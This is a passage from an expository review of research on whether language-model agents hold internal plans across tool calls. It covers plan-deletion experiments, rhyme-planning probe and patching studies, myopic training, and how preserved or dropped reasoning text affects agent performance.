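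They also tested agents on 31 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13% lower on average, and the DeepSeek agents often went back and forth between navigation and patching without ever validating. Compliance may have been higher on the older benchmark because the models were familiar with it, or because its bugs were easier.

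### Two plans that differ in one phrase

Deleting a plan shows how much the agent's behavior with the plan differs from its default behavior. If the two match, the deletion changes little, even if the agent would have faithfully followed a different plan. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) designed an experiment to address this problem.

They selected 160 tasks in which the agent needs two pieces of information and can look up either one first. The tasks came from a simulated shop, a simulated airline and AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications for uses such as travel, messaging and banking. For each task, they prepared two plans, A and B, that differed only in the phrase that sets the priority. In one shop task, for example, a customer wants to change one order and cancel another. Plan A puts the order to be changed first, and plan B puts the order to be cancelled first.

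Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, attempted each task twice with each plan and once with no plan, then did the same with a second wording of the plans. This produced 3,200 runs. A run normally ended when the agent looked up one of the two targets. Li and colleagues also counted runs that ended for other reasons, such as an attempt to change data.

In the shop tasks, Luna read A first in 90.89% of runs with the A plan, 84.90% with no plan and 0.26% with the B plan. Let $p_A(P_A)$, $p_A(\varnothing)$ and $p_A(P_B)$ stand for these three rates. The effect of switching from the B plan to the A plan splits into two parts:

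$$p_A(P_A) - p_A(P_B) = \left[p_A(P_A) - p_A(\varnothing)\right] + \left[p_A(\varnothing) - p_A(P_B)\right]$$

$$90.63 = 5.99 + 84.64$$

The equation adds the no-plan rate and subtracts it again, so it holds for any three numbers. A researcher who deleted the A plan would measure the 5.99 points. The 84.64 points are the difference between the agent's default behaviour and its behaviour under the B plan, which deleting the A plan doesn't reveal.

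Luna read A first in 84.90% of runs without the A plan, so the plan could have raised that rate by at most 15.10 points. Luna read B first in 94.01% of runs with the B plan and 2.60% without it, a difference of 91.41 points. A researcher who tests this model by deleting a plan could therefore conclude that the plan hardly matters or that it matters a great deal, depending on which plan they delete.

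The 5.99 points still correctly measure how much the A plan changed Luna's behaviour compared with no plan. But it would be a mistake to infer from that small number that written priorities in general have little influence on Luna. Li and colleagues call this mistake the default trap.

The same pattern appeared in all six combinations of model and task group. The table shows effects in percentage points:

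| Tasks and model | Switching from B plan to A plan | A plan compared with none | B plan compared with none |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shop, Luna | 90.63 | 5.99 | 91.41 |
| Shop, GPT-5.4 mini | 76.82 | 5.73 | 76.30 |
| Airline, Luna | 99.11 | 9.82 | 100.00 |
| Airline, GPT-5.4 mini | 92.86 | 24.11 | 91.96 |
| AgentDojo, Luna | 67.36 | 18.75 | 48.61 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 mini | 68.75 | 20.83 | 57.64 |

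The first two columns show how often the agent read A first, and the last shows how often it read B first. The plans had less effect on the order in AgentDojo. In one hotel search, the A plan put ratings first and the B plan put prices first, but Luna asked for prices first in all five runs with the first wording, including the one with no plan.

These agents followed the written priority far more closely than Devstral-small followed the reordered plan for fixing bugs. The models and tasks differ. Li and colleagues chose cases in which either order was acceptable, whereas patching before reproducing a bug conflicts with Devstral-small's usual workflow. A model may follow a plan's order readily when it has no strong reason or tendency to do otherwise.

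### Reversing the list

To test how fixed the default was, Li and colleagues took 40 shop and airline tasks in which A was the first record in the customer's account list and B was the last. They showed the agent the list in its original order or reversed, keeping the records, plans and target names the same. This time they also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Without a written priority, the agents mostly started at the top of the list. With no plan, Luna read A first in 96.7% of the shop runs when A was at the top and never when it was at the bottom. Across all the models and both groups of tasks, the rate was between 63.3 and 98.3 points lower when A was at the bottom.

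The plans worked equally well in both list orders. Switching between the plans changed the rate of reading A first by 100 percentage points in five of the six combinations and by 96.7 in the sixth. But the apparent effect of the A plan on Luna in the shop tasks, compared with no plan, rose from 3.3 points to 100 when the list was reversed. A researcher who tested the A plan only by deleting it would draw opposite conclusions about its importance depending on the order of the same records.

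### Effects on finishing the task

Li and colleagues also had agents work through 40 tasks to the end, in 1,080 runs with the same three models. In the shop and airline tasks, success with a plan minus success without one ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 points. All twelve confidence intervals included or touched zero, but they were too wide to rule out a meaningful benefit or harm.

Luna completed 80.0% of the shop tasks with no plan, 77.8% with the A plan and 75.6% with the B plan. In AgentDojo, Gemini's success fell from 100% to 86.1% and 80.6%, but this group had only 12 tasks. Which record the agent reads first may not matter much for success when it needs both anyway, so these results don't show whether a plan that settles a more important choice would help.

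A plan can also make an agent use more tokens without improving its success rate. Gemini completed 30.8% of the airline tasks both with no plan and with the A plan, but its average token use rose from about 90,700 to 133,800.

A further experiment tested how much of the plan the agents needed. A single sentence about what to look up first shifted the rate of reading A first by 86.7 to 100 points in the shop and airline tasks, similar to the effect of a full plan. This measure therefore shows that the agents followed an instruction about their next choice, but not that they used the later steps. The remaining text also had some effect, since guidance that set no priority raised the rate of reading A first by 26.7 points with GPT-5.4 mini in the airline tasks.

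### Following a plan one call at a time

In both sets of experiments, the plan remained in the context while the agent worked. If $p$ is the text of the plan, an interleaved agent draws each new call from:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(q, p, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$$

Changing $p$ can change every call, even if the model represents nothing about later calls while it writes the current one. It could read the plan, check the record for the first unfinished step, write that call, and repeat this in the next cycle. Such an agent could follow a ten-step plan perfectly without ever holding more than the next step in its activations. The experiments establish that agents are sensitive to plan text in their context, but the agents may have no plan beyond that text. Li and colleagues likewise note that one can't tell from their equation whether the model uses a hidden plan.

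An agent that ignores its written plan isn't thereby showing that it has an internal one. Devstral-small may have reproduced bugs before patching because it had already decided on that order, or because it had learned to write a test whenever it had just found the relevant code. Pengi played in an orderly way without a plan, and an agent doesn't need a plan to read the top record in a list.

But an internal plan could also produce all of these results. A model might read the written plan, form a representation of several later calls, and use it to choose them. Changing the text in the prompt would then change that representation too, so the agent would behave the same way with or without an internal plan. Separating the two possibilities requires changing the activations while leaving the text alone.

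## What counts as an internal plan

If a researcher changes an agent's activations but not its text, and a later tool call changes as a result, those activations helped determine the call. They may still not encode a plan. They might represent only that the task is some kind of comparison, or only a word in the question that the model would have used again anyway when generating the later call.

### Five conditions

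Take the agent that has to compare Google with Instagram's parent company, at the point where it is writing its first call, the lookup of Google. The comparison is three calls away. An internal plan that includes the comparison would meet these conditions:

1. The activations carry information about the comparison.
2. The information is there before any text settles that the comparison will happen.
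3. Changing the information changes the later call.
4. The information also shapes the steps that lead to that call.
5. The information stays in place until circumstances change, and the model then revises it.

The first three conditions define what it means for information about a later action to help cause that action. The last two are further requirements, and a model could meet the first three without meeting them.

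Condition 1 tests whether a simple probe can read the later call from the model's activations and do better than a baseline that uses only obvious features of the text. A powerful enough reader of the text could work out anything the probe finds, because the model computes its activations from that text. For the same reason, a plan can't explain every difference between runs. An agent given the same prompt many times might start with Google in half the runs and Instagram in the other half, because the software picks tokens partly at random. The activations on the prompt are the same every time, so they can't contain the choice.

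Condition 2 rules out calls that the model has already listed in its reasoning text, or that a written plan in the prompt names.

For condition 3, let $h$ be the activation at an earlier position, $h'$ the one that a researcher puts in its place, and $a_{t+k}$ the call $k$ steps later. With $\mathrm{do}$ marking the intervention, the condition is:

$$P(a_{t+k} \mid \mathrm{do}(h = h')) \neq P(a_{t+k} \mid h)$$

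A difference in the output isn't enough to show a plan, because damaging an activation can also disrupt the output. The change must also fit the task that $h'$ came from. If that task ends by adding the two employee counts, the agent should now add them.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls the third condition forward planning and the fourth backward planning, and requires both. In the paper's example, a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect that intermediate word. An agent's lookup of Instagram is a better candidate for backward planning, because the agent needs it only to make the parent-company request that follows.

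The fifth condition comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention adds something to a person's desires and beliefs by settling what they will do. Someone who wants both to go to a concert and to stay at home can keep weighing the two. Once she decides to go, she normally stops weighing them, starts thinking about tickets, and turns down a dinner at the same hour. Bratman argued that people need such commitments because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions. They can still drop a commitment for a good reason, such as the concert being cancelled. He also stressed that plans are usually partial, with the goal fixed and many of the details left for later.

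Under this condition, a plan to compare Google with Meta should survive if the lookup of Google returns what the agent expected, but change if the knowledge base lists a different owner for Instagram. An agent that works out each call from scratch will also respond to the new owner, but it has no earlier commitment to revise.

### What else could produce the same evidence

One alternative to a plan is a forecast that plays no part in producing the output. Hanna and Ameisen mention a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, though the task requires no planning. Bratman made the same distinction for people. A marathon runner may expect to wear down his shoes without intending to, and he won't look for rough ground if the road turns out to be smooth. Such a forecast can meet the first two conditions but fail the third.

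A trained habit, such as Devstral-small's usual order for fixing bugs, can also make later steps predictable. Activations during the search for the faulty code could predict the patch even if the model had learned only what to do next in each situation. A researcher could test for this by replacing the reproduction test, which comes between the search and the patch, with an unrelated step. An agent acting only from habit would continue from wherever the replacement left it, while a planning agent would return to the missing test. An agent that reread its task might also return, so returning would be evidence against habit but wouldn't establish that the agent had a plan.

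Recognition of the task type is harder to exclude, because it can meet the first four conditions. A representation of "this is a comparison" exists early and affects both the final call and the lookups before it. A plan should contain more specific information. It should distinguish two comparison tasks that differ in one later call, and changing it should alter only that call.

The last alternative to an internal plan is that the model is rereading a written plan. Changing the activations over the plan's text will change the calls, much as editing the text would, so this effect alone doesn't show that the model has an internal plan. A single word can serve the same function as a whole written plan, which is the main problem in interpreting the experiments on poetry.

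### Features of an answer, read in advance

The broadest claim about planning within a single response is based on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with their base versions. They trained probes on the activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the coming answer: its length, its number of reasoning steps, which of four animals a story would feature, which option the model would pick after reasoning, whether its answer to a hard question would be correct, and whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts.

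For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.85. It fell to 0.64 when the probe was trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another. For the number of reasoning steps, the two correlations were 0.82 and 0.66. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response while they process the prompt.

These results bear only on the first two conditions. A harder mathematics problem takes more steps, so a probe that detects difficulty would predict the number of steps without finding any plan for them. For the facts with a fixed set of options, the main comparison was with random guessing, which is much easier to beat than a classifier that uses the prompt. Answer correctness, one of the six targets, is also a poor candidate for a plan. The probe could predict it, but a model that gives a wrong answer presumably didn't plan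 to.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal result by intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. On Llama-3-8B, their probe predicted the coming animal with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer, close to the original finding. They then copied the last token's activations at all layers from one prompt into another whose story had a different animal. The model switched to the first story's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and to any different animal in fewer than 30%.

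This patch doesn't prove that the model made no use of the information, which may also be present at earlier tokens that the patch didn't touch. But the sentences showed little sign of preparation either. In one, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, but that description would fit many other animals.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because the last word of a line has to fit the words just before it and also rhyme with an earlier line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

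The researchers traced the computation using features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network picks out of the model. A feature often corresponds to one concept. At the line break, before the second line began, features for words that rhyme with "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line tended to end in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the line could end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The intervention worked only at the line break.

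Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the earlier words in the line, replacing the comparison with wording that suited "habit". The "rabbit" features had promoted other features that are active before phrases such as "like a". In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with an injected "rabbit" or "green" in 70% of cases. One of the published "rabbit" successes ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word.

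Of the evidence on planning within a response, this comes closest to meeting the first four conditions together. Features for the later word were active before the text determined it, and the interventions changed both that word, in the intended direction, and the wording leading up to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They present their case studies as successes and say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Haiku is also a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

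### The same test on open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler intervention on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected lines of verse for ten rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", and averaged the model's activations at the end of the lines for each one. To push the model from one rhyme towards another, they added the scaled difference between the averages to the activation at a single token:

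$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}})$$

Researchers call this steering. When Maar and colleagues steered at the last word of the first line, nearly every model produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed. To check the words in between, they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. It chose the right rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line had made that rhyme more likely. Lines written under steering also made the new rhyme more likely. With steering, one couplet that would have ended in "every trick" ended in "sun and rain". Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

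Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, came to a much narrower conclusion after studying 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used a probe at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later on average. In the largest model of each family, this probe did clearly better than one placed a token later, and in Gemma-3 its advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In ordinary text, a probe used to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

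Then they patched. With "She felt a sudden sense of fright", for example, they replaced the activation at one position with the one from the same line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table gives that rate, over five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, when they replaced the activations at all layers:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
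|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information that the probes detected at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 and peaked at 63% (confidence interval 48% to 78%). They traced most of the effect to five attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that copy information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching only that route produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples.

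### Planning a rhyme or rereading a word

The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. The studies disagree mostly about how to interpret the last word.

In the early layers, the activation at "fright" contains little beyond the word itself. Replacing it with the activation for "fear" is almost the same as editing the prompt, and any model that can rhyme would respond to an edited prompt. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the patch worked at every layer, as expected if the model kept going back to the word. The last-word results therefore show only that the rhyme word matters. They leave open whether the model had chosen anything before it wrote the line, so Ma and Rui's reading is safer on this point.

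Maar and colleagues make a better argument from the words leading up to the rhyme, but rereading could explain those too, if the model attended to the first line's rhyme word at each step and favoured phrases that tend to lead to a rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, they found two attention heads that attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line and contributed mainly near that line's end. A model that rereads in this way lets a later constraint shape its present choices, which is part of condition 4. But the constraint is already in the text, and the model needn't have picked a particular word. Steering towards "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other, changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

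The circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found in the larger Qwen-3 models works similarly. The model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending make it attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features there, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets their definition of forward planning. But the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did, so Hanna and Ameisen found no strong backward planning.

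That last result conflicts with the finding of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen3 models. They removed the first line before asking for the missing word, so the rhyme had to come from the rest of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place for their main comparison, which could have hidden a modest contribution from the words in between.

Ma and Rui don't help settle this, because they scored only the rhyme, and the prompts they print already contain the first three words of the second line. Their null results at the line break are also limited evidence, because if a model can get the rhyme from two places, its rhyme may not change when only one of them is patched. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma3 27B's attention to either the last word or the line break, it still rhymed well, and it failed only when they blocked both.

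### Plans one word ahead

A clearer case of backward planning covers a much shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 14B usually got "an" right, while the models below 2 billion parameters always wrote "a". In the 14B model, features for the coming noun were active before the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases that a model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a", which models tend to write by default. The noun features worked largely through other features that promote the article, and their effect was much weaker when the researchers held those other features fixed.

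Maar and colleagues reported the corresponding effect in question answering for all 23 models. For instance, when they steered from "eye" to "heart" at the question mark, the answers shifted from "an" towards "a". They used only questions that small models could answer easily, and they looked for a shift rather than a high success rate, which may be why they found planning in smaller models than Hanna and Ameisen did. Their steering vector is also less specific, because it contains every average difference between "eye" questions and "heart" questions, possibly including the expected article itself.

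A variant of Hanna and Ameisen's task comes close to testing the fifth condition. Models read about animals leaving a group and had to finish a sentence such as "Now, there are 3". The smaller models could do the subtraction but often chose the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". When the researchers forced the wrong verb, the smaller models nearly always kept the correct number. Qwen-3 14B and 32B often changed it to fit the verb, which made the answer wrong. After "is", they tended to write 1, however many animals were left. Bratman's planner would have kept the number, because a grammatical error doesn't change how many animals are left.

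### Unspoken results and unused alternatives

Models can also carry out longer computations internally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that takes any activation and lists the words it makes a model more likely to write, immediately or later, on average across many contexts. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while computing 3² − 2 internally. When the model was halfway through the word "crookedly", the list included "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. When the model counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the output.

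The model was evidently holding intermediate results that it never wrote down. But these examples don't show it holding steps in advance. "Nine" came a few layers before "seven" at the same token, as part of a calculation already in progress, and "halfway" describes progress on a task already under way. If the model had a plan for the sum, it would represent the upcoming subtraction while it was still squaring. The experiment does show that a model can work on one thing while writing another, which an agent with an internal plan would have to do.

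*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2026) measures how far ahead such computation reaches by compressing a model's activations into short codes and testing how much the codes reveal about later text. It covers artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary language. The planning horizon depended on the task. The models also kept information about correct continuations that they didn't use, and their predictions drew most heavily on recent computations. An agent that kept alternatives in this way could fall back on them when a tool call failed. But the evidence is observational, like evidence from probes.

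### Three hypotheses about agents

None of these experiments involved a tool call, and their causal evidence covers planning over at most one line of verse. An agent's later calls may come hundreds of tokens after its first. There are at least three possibilities for what the model represents internally while it writes that first call.

The model might hold the whole plan, so that its activations during the Google lookup already specify the Instagram lookup, the parent-company request and the comparison. It might hold only the goal and the next step, which is close to Bratman's idea of a partial plan. Or it might hold only the current call and work out each call from the context. Haiku's "rabbit" looks like a goal that guides the steps towards it. The Qwen-3 circuit is closer to the third possibility, because it retrieves the rhyme when the line is about to end.

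The hypotheses make different predictions about the first call:

| What the model holds | Single-shot planning | Interleaved execution |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | Probes can read all the later calls, and changing one in the activations changes it in the written plan | Probes can read later calls before any observation arrives; expected observations leave them alone and surprising ones revise them |
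| The goal and the next step | Probes can read the goal and the second call, but the third only as far as the goal implies it | The goal is readable throughout, and details of the next call may change with each observation |
| Only the current call | Probes do no better than simple features of the text on later calls | Each call becomes readable only after the latest observation, and changing activations from earlier calls has no effect if the model can still read the text |

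To tell the first two apart, a researcher needs a later call that the goal doesn't determine. Across many questions like the one about Instagram, an agent might sometimes get the parent company from the knowledge base and sometimes from a web search. If the agent holds the whole plan, a probe on the first call should predict which tool it will use for the third. Swapping in activations from a run that later uses the web search should change the third call and leave the second unchanged.

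The rhyme studies show why that swap should be at the tokens of the first call rather than over the question. The model can attend to the question while writing every later call, so patching the activations over the question could change all of those calls under any of the hypotheses. Similarly, patching "fright" changed the rhyme even in models with no sign of a plan at the line break. The first call should also be the same in both runs, because otherwise the later calls might change in response to its text.

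The second and third hypotheses are harder to separate, because a model can recover its goal by rereading the question. An open-ended task, such as finding something surprising about Google, would be a better test because the agent has to pick a goal that the prompt doesn't state. If its reasoning text never mentions that goal, but changing the goal's representation in the activations redirects several later calls, rereading the prompt wouldn't explain the result.

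The answer could also differ between the two designs in the same model. In single-shot planning, the model needs the later calls within the same response, and no observation can overturn an early commitment. An interleaved agent may gain little from choosing its fourth call before it has seen the first result. Training could matter as well. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that predicting the next word of existing text gives a model little reason to plan, because the text supplies the right word even when the model would have chosen badly. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own earlier choices, which may put more pressure on it to plan. Models trained that way on long tasks with tools could therefore plan more than the models in the rhyme experiments.

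## What can carry a plan from one tool call to the next

An interleaved agent's model may have an internal plan while it writes a tool call. That plan can affect the next call only if something preserves it or lets the model rebuild it.

### Tokens, sampling and the cache

The model's weights don't change during a task, so it can't store a plan there. Everything else it computes comes from the tokens in the context, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. Let $h_i^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and let $C_n$ be the key-value cache. Then:

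$$h_i^{\ell} = f_\ell(x_1, \ldots, x_i), \qquad C_n = g(x_1, \ldots, x_n), \qquad x_{n+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

The cache adds no memory beyond the agent's context. Another computer with the same model and context but an empty cache would compute the same probabilities for the next token, apart from rounding. Sampling adds no memory either, because only the chosen token is kept. An agent can save a note in a file, but the model can read it only when a tool returns it as an observation.

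An unwritten plan can still last from one call to the next. While writing the Google call, the model could compute that a comparison will follow. The keys and values for the call's tokens remain available after the observation arrives, and later positions can read them through attention. Because these keys and values are computed from the text, the text determines such a plan even though it doesn't state it.

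The attention mask limits what such a plan can contain because it prevents an observation from changing earlier positions. If the model predicted "Meta" but the knowledge base lists a different owner for Instagram, the positions of the first call still encode that prediction for the rest of the task. The model has to compute the revised plan at new positions, and later positions have to use that plan instead of the old one.

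The number of layers also limits how many times a model can revise a plan without writing it down. Each layer reads only what the layer below it produced, at its own position and earlier ones. If a model with 80 layers works out a plan at layer 40, only the layers above can read it at later positions, so a revision that builds on it appears at layer 41 or higher. Each further revision appears at a higher layer than the last, until no layers are left. Writing the plan down removes this limit, because written tokens enter at the bottom layer. The model can also work out the plan again from the text at every call, but then it isn't carrying the plan from one call to the next.

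All this assumes that the software keeps the whole cache or recomputes it. Some systems save memory by deleting some cache entries without recomputing the rest. The model computed the remaining entries while the deleted text was still in its context, so they can carry information that the remaining text doesn't determine.

### Whether models prepare for later tokens

At later positions, a model can use information it computed at earlier ones, even if it didn't compute that information for later use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two explanations for why earlier positions contain information that is useful later. Under *pre-caching*, the model has learned to compute something that doesn't help with the next token but will help later. Under *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens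 to be useful later too.

Wu and colleagues separated them using what they call myopic training. Normally, an error in predicting a later token also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions that fed into the prediction. Myopic training blocks that adjustment, so the model is not trained to prepare for later tokens. The resulting increase in prediction error, or loss, measures how much preparation helps.

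They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a coin flip $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output:

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

A two-layer model cannot easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up later. The ordinary model seems to have learned to do this. Probes detected $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$, although the output at that position never uses it. They detected it even with $p = 0.01$, when about 90% of the sines are never needed. The myopic models did little or no better than a model that always outputs zero.

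Preparation mattered much less for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on 64-token passages. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could see only the current token. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters, so larger models may prepare more.

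*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds another explanation, called circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position can also appear at others where it has no use. When Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on children's stories, again in 64-token passages, the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is six times the one for GPT-2, although the models are smaller. The two studies used different texts and different forms of myopic training. Wu and colleagues still let later errors adjust the weights that produce keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues describe blocking those adjustments too, which would make it harder for a model to learn what to read from earlier text.

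Rofin and colleagues also removed individual features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and compared the effects on the next token and on later tokens. The features that mattered mainly for later tokens contributed less than other features to predictions of text up to five tokens further ahead. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that in artificial grammars, the computation before the output mostly concerned the next few tokens, but in path-finding problems it also contained a fair amount of information about later tokens.

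The choice between these explanations matters less for agents than it may seem, because a breadcrumb can help bring about a later action, as an internal plan does. A model might represent the whole comparison while it writes the Google call because this helps it write "Google". That representation is a breadcrumb if later positions read it and use it to choose the next lookup. The experiments used 64-token passages, and a single observation between two tool calls can be longer than that, so they leave open whether models use such representations over longer distances.

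### Keeping the full history

In the standard loop, the model's earlier reasoning text stays in the context. Anthropic's *Thinking* treats a series of tool calls and results as a single turn by the model. When a developer's software returns a tool result, it must include the model's earlier reasoning, unchanged. The developer usually can't read this reasoning in full, because many Claude models return a summary or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy that Anthropic's servers decrypt for the next run. The model receives the decrypted reasoning as ordinary tokens, although from outside it can look like a private memory.

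When the model has the full history, a plan can pass between calls as text, activations, or both, so an internal plan is hardest to identify in this case. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example in which a user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. In one version, the model reasons only before the first call, where it writes that it has to do the calculation and then check the database. After the calculator returns 7,500, it writes the database query without any new reasoning. The model had already written down the second step, but someone who saw only the calls might think it had followed an unwritten plan.

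### Dropping the reasoning text

If the software deletes the reasoning between calls and keeps only the calls and observations, it can also erase plans the model never wrote down. When the model wrote the Google call, its activations could draw on the reasoning just before it. Without that reasoning, the software has to compute new keys and values for the call, and these can't carry a plan that depended on the deleted text. The recomputation also costs money, because clearing reasoning invalidates the prompt cache from that point on, as Anthropic's *Context editing* warns.

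Developers have started keeping more of this text. In 2025, Anthropic's service automatically removed reasoning from earlier user turns, but the reasoning had to stay during a series of tool calls because losing it could break the model's "reasoning continuity", according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later Opus and Sonnet models keep all earlier reasoning by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide to its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, makes the same distinction between user turns and tool calls. OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning improved results on SWE-bench by about 3%.

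OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, drops the model's reasoning between calls, while its newer one, Responses, preserves it. In *Why We Built the Responses API*, Coffey and Mital (2025) report that GPT-5 scored 5% better through the newer interface on TAUBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and they attribute the gain solely to the preserved reasoning.

The largest published differences come from MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer that tested its M2 model with and without its earlier reasoning:

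| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

An agent that loses all its earlier reasoning does much worse on τ²-bench but still fixes almost as many bugs on SWE-bench Verified. One possible reason is that a coding agent can see its progress in the files and test results, whereas a customer-service agent may have worked out what the shop's rules allow without any tool output recording it.

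Developers published these figures to persuade customers to send the reasoning back, and gave no error bars or detailed method. MiniMax designed M2 to see its earlier reasoning. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* tells users that the model's "context is its memory" and traces many complaints about poor performance to discarded reasoning. A model that learned to work without its earlier reasoning might lose less when that reasoning is discarded.

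The comparisons are good evidence that agents use what they wrote earlier, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from plans, because reasoning text also contains facts, guesses and intermediate results. They provide little evidence about internal plans, because dropping the text also removes the activations computed from it.

### Summaries and separate models

When a conversation gets too long, software can replace the history with a summary. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* recommends replacing all the earlier turns with a single message that contains the summary and the user's next instruction. The model then "thinks afresh" on the shorter text. No activations from the old history remain, so the model can continue an unwritten plan only if it can work out the plan again from the summary. If the same model writes the summary with the whole history in its context, the plan may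 influence what it includes and so get written down. A different model writing the summary would have to infer the plan from the conversation's text.

Anthropic says that it trains its models on long tasks with this method, and that the method works about as well as more elaborate ones for most uses. It gives no numbers, but if this is right, agents can do a lot of long work without carrying activations over from the start. Anthropic advises against summarising while a tool call is pending, so that the model can finish that step with its reasoning intact.

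When the planner and executor have different weights, as in *Plan-and-Act*, only text can pass between them, and the executor computes its own activations from that text. If the planner's activations favour a web search for Instagram's parent company but it writes only "find the parent company", the executor will choose its own method. The same holds when one set of weights does both jobs from separate prompts, as a ReWOO planner and solver can, because neither run includes the other's cache. The executor can't inherit the planner's internal plan, though it could form its own after reading the text.

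Switching models partway through a task has a similar effect. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 can read the encrypted reasoning of earlier Claude models such as Opus 5, but those models can't read Fable 5.1's. A model that can't read the previous model's reasoning "re-plans without that reasoning", which Anthropic warns can make the next turn slower and more expensive. A model that can read it still receives only the previous model's words.

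### The same run with and without its plan

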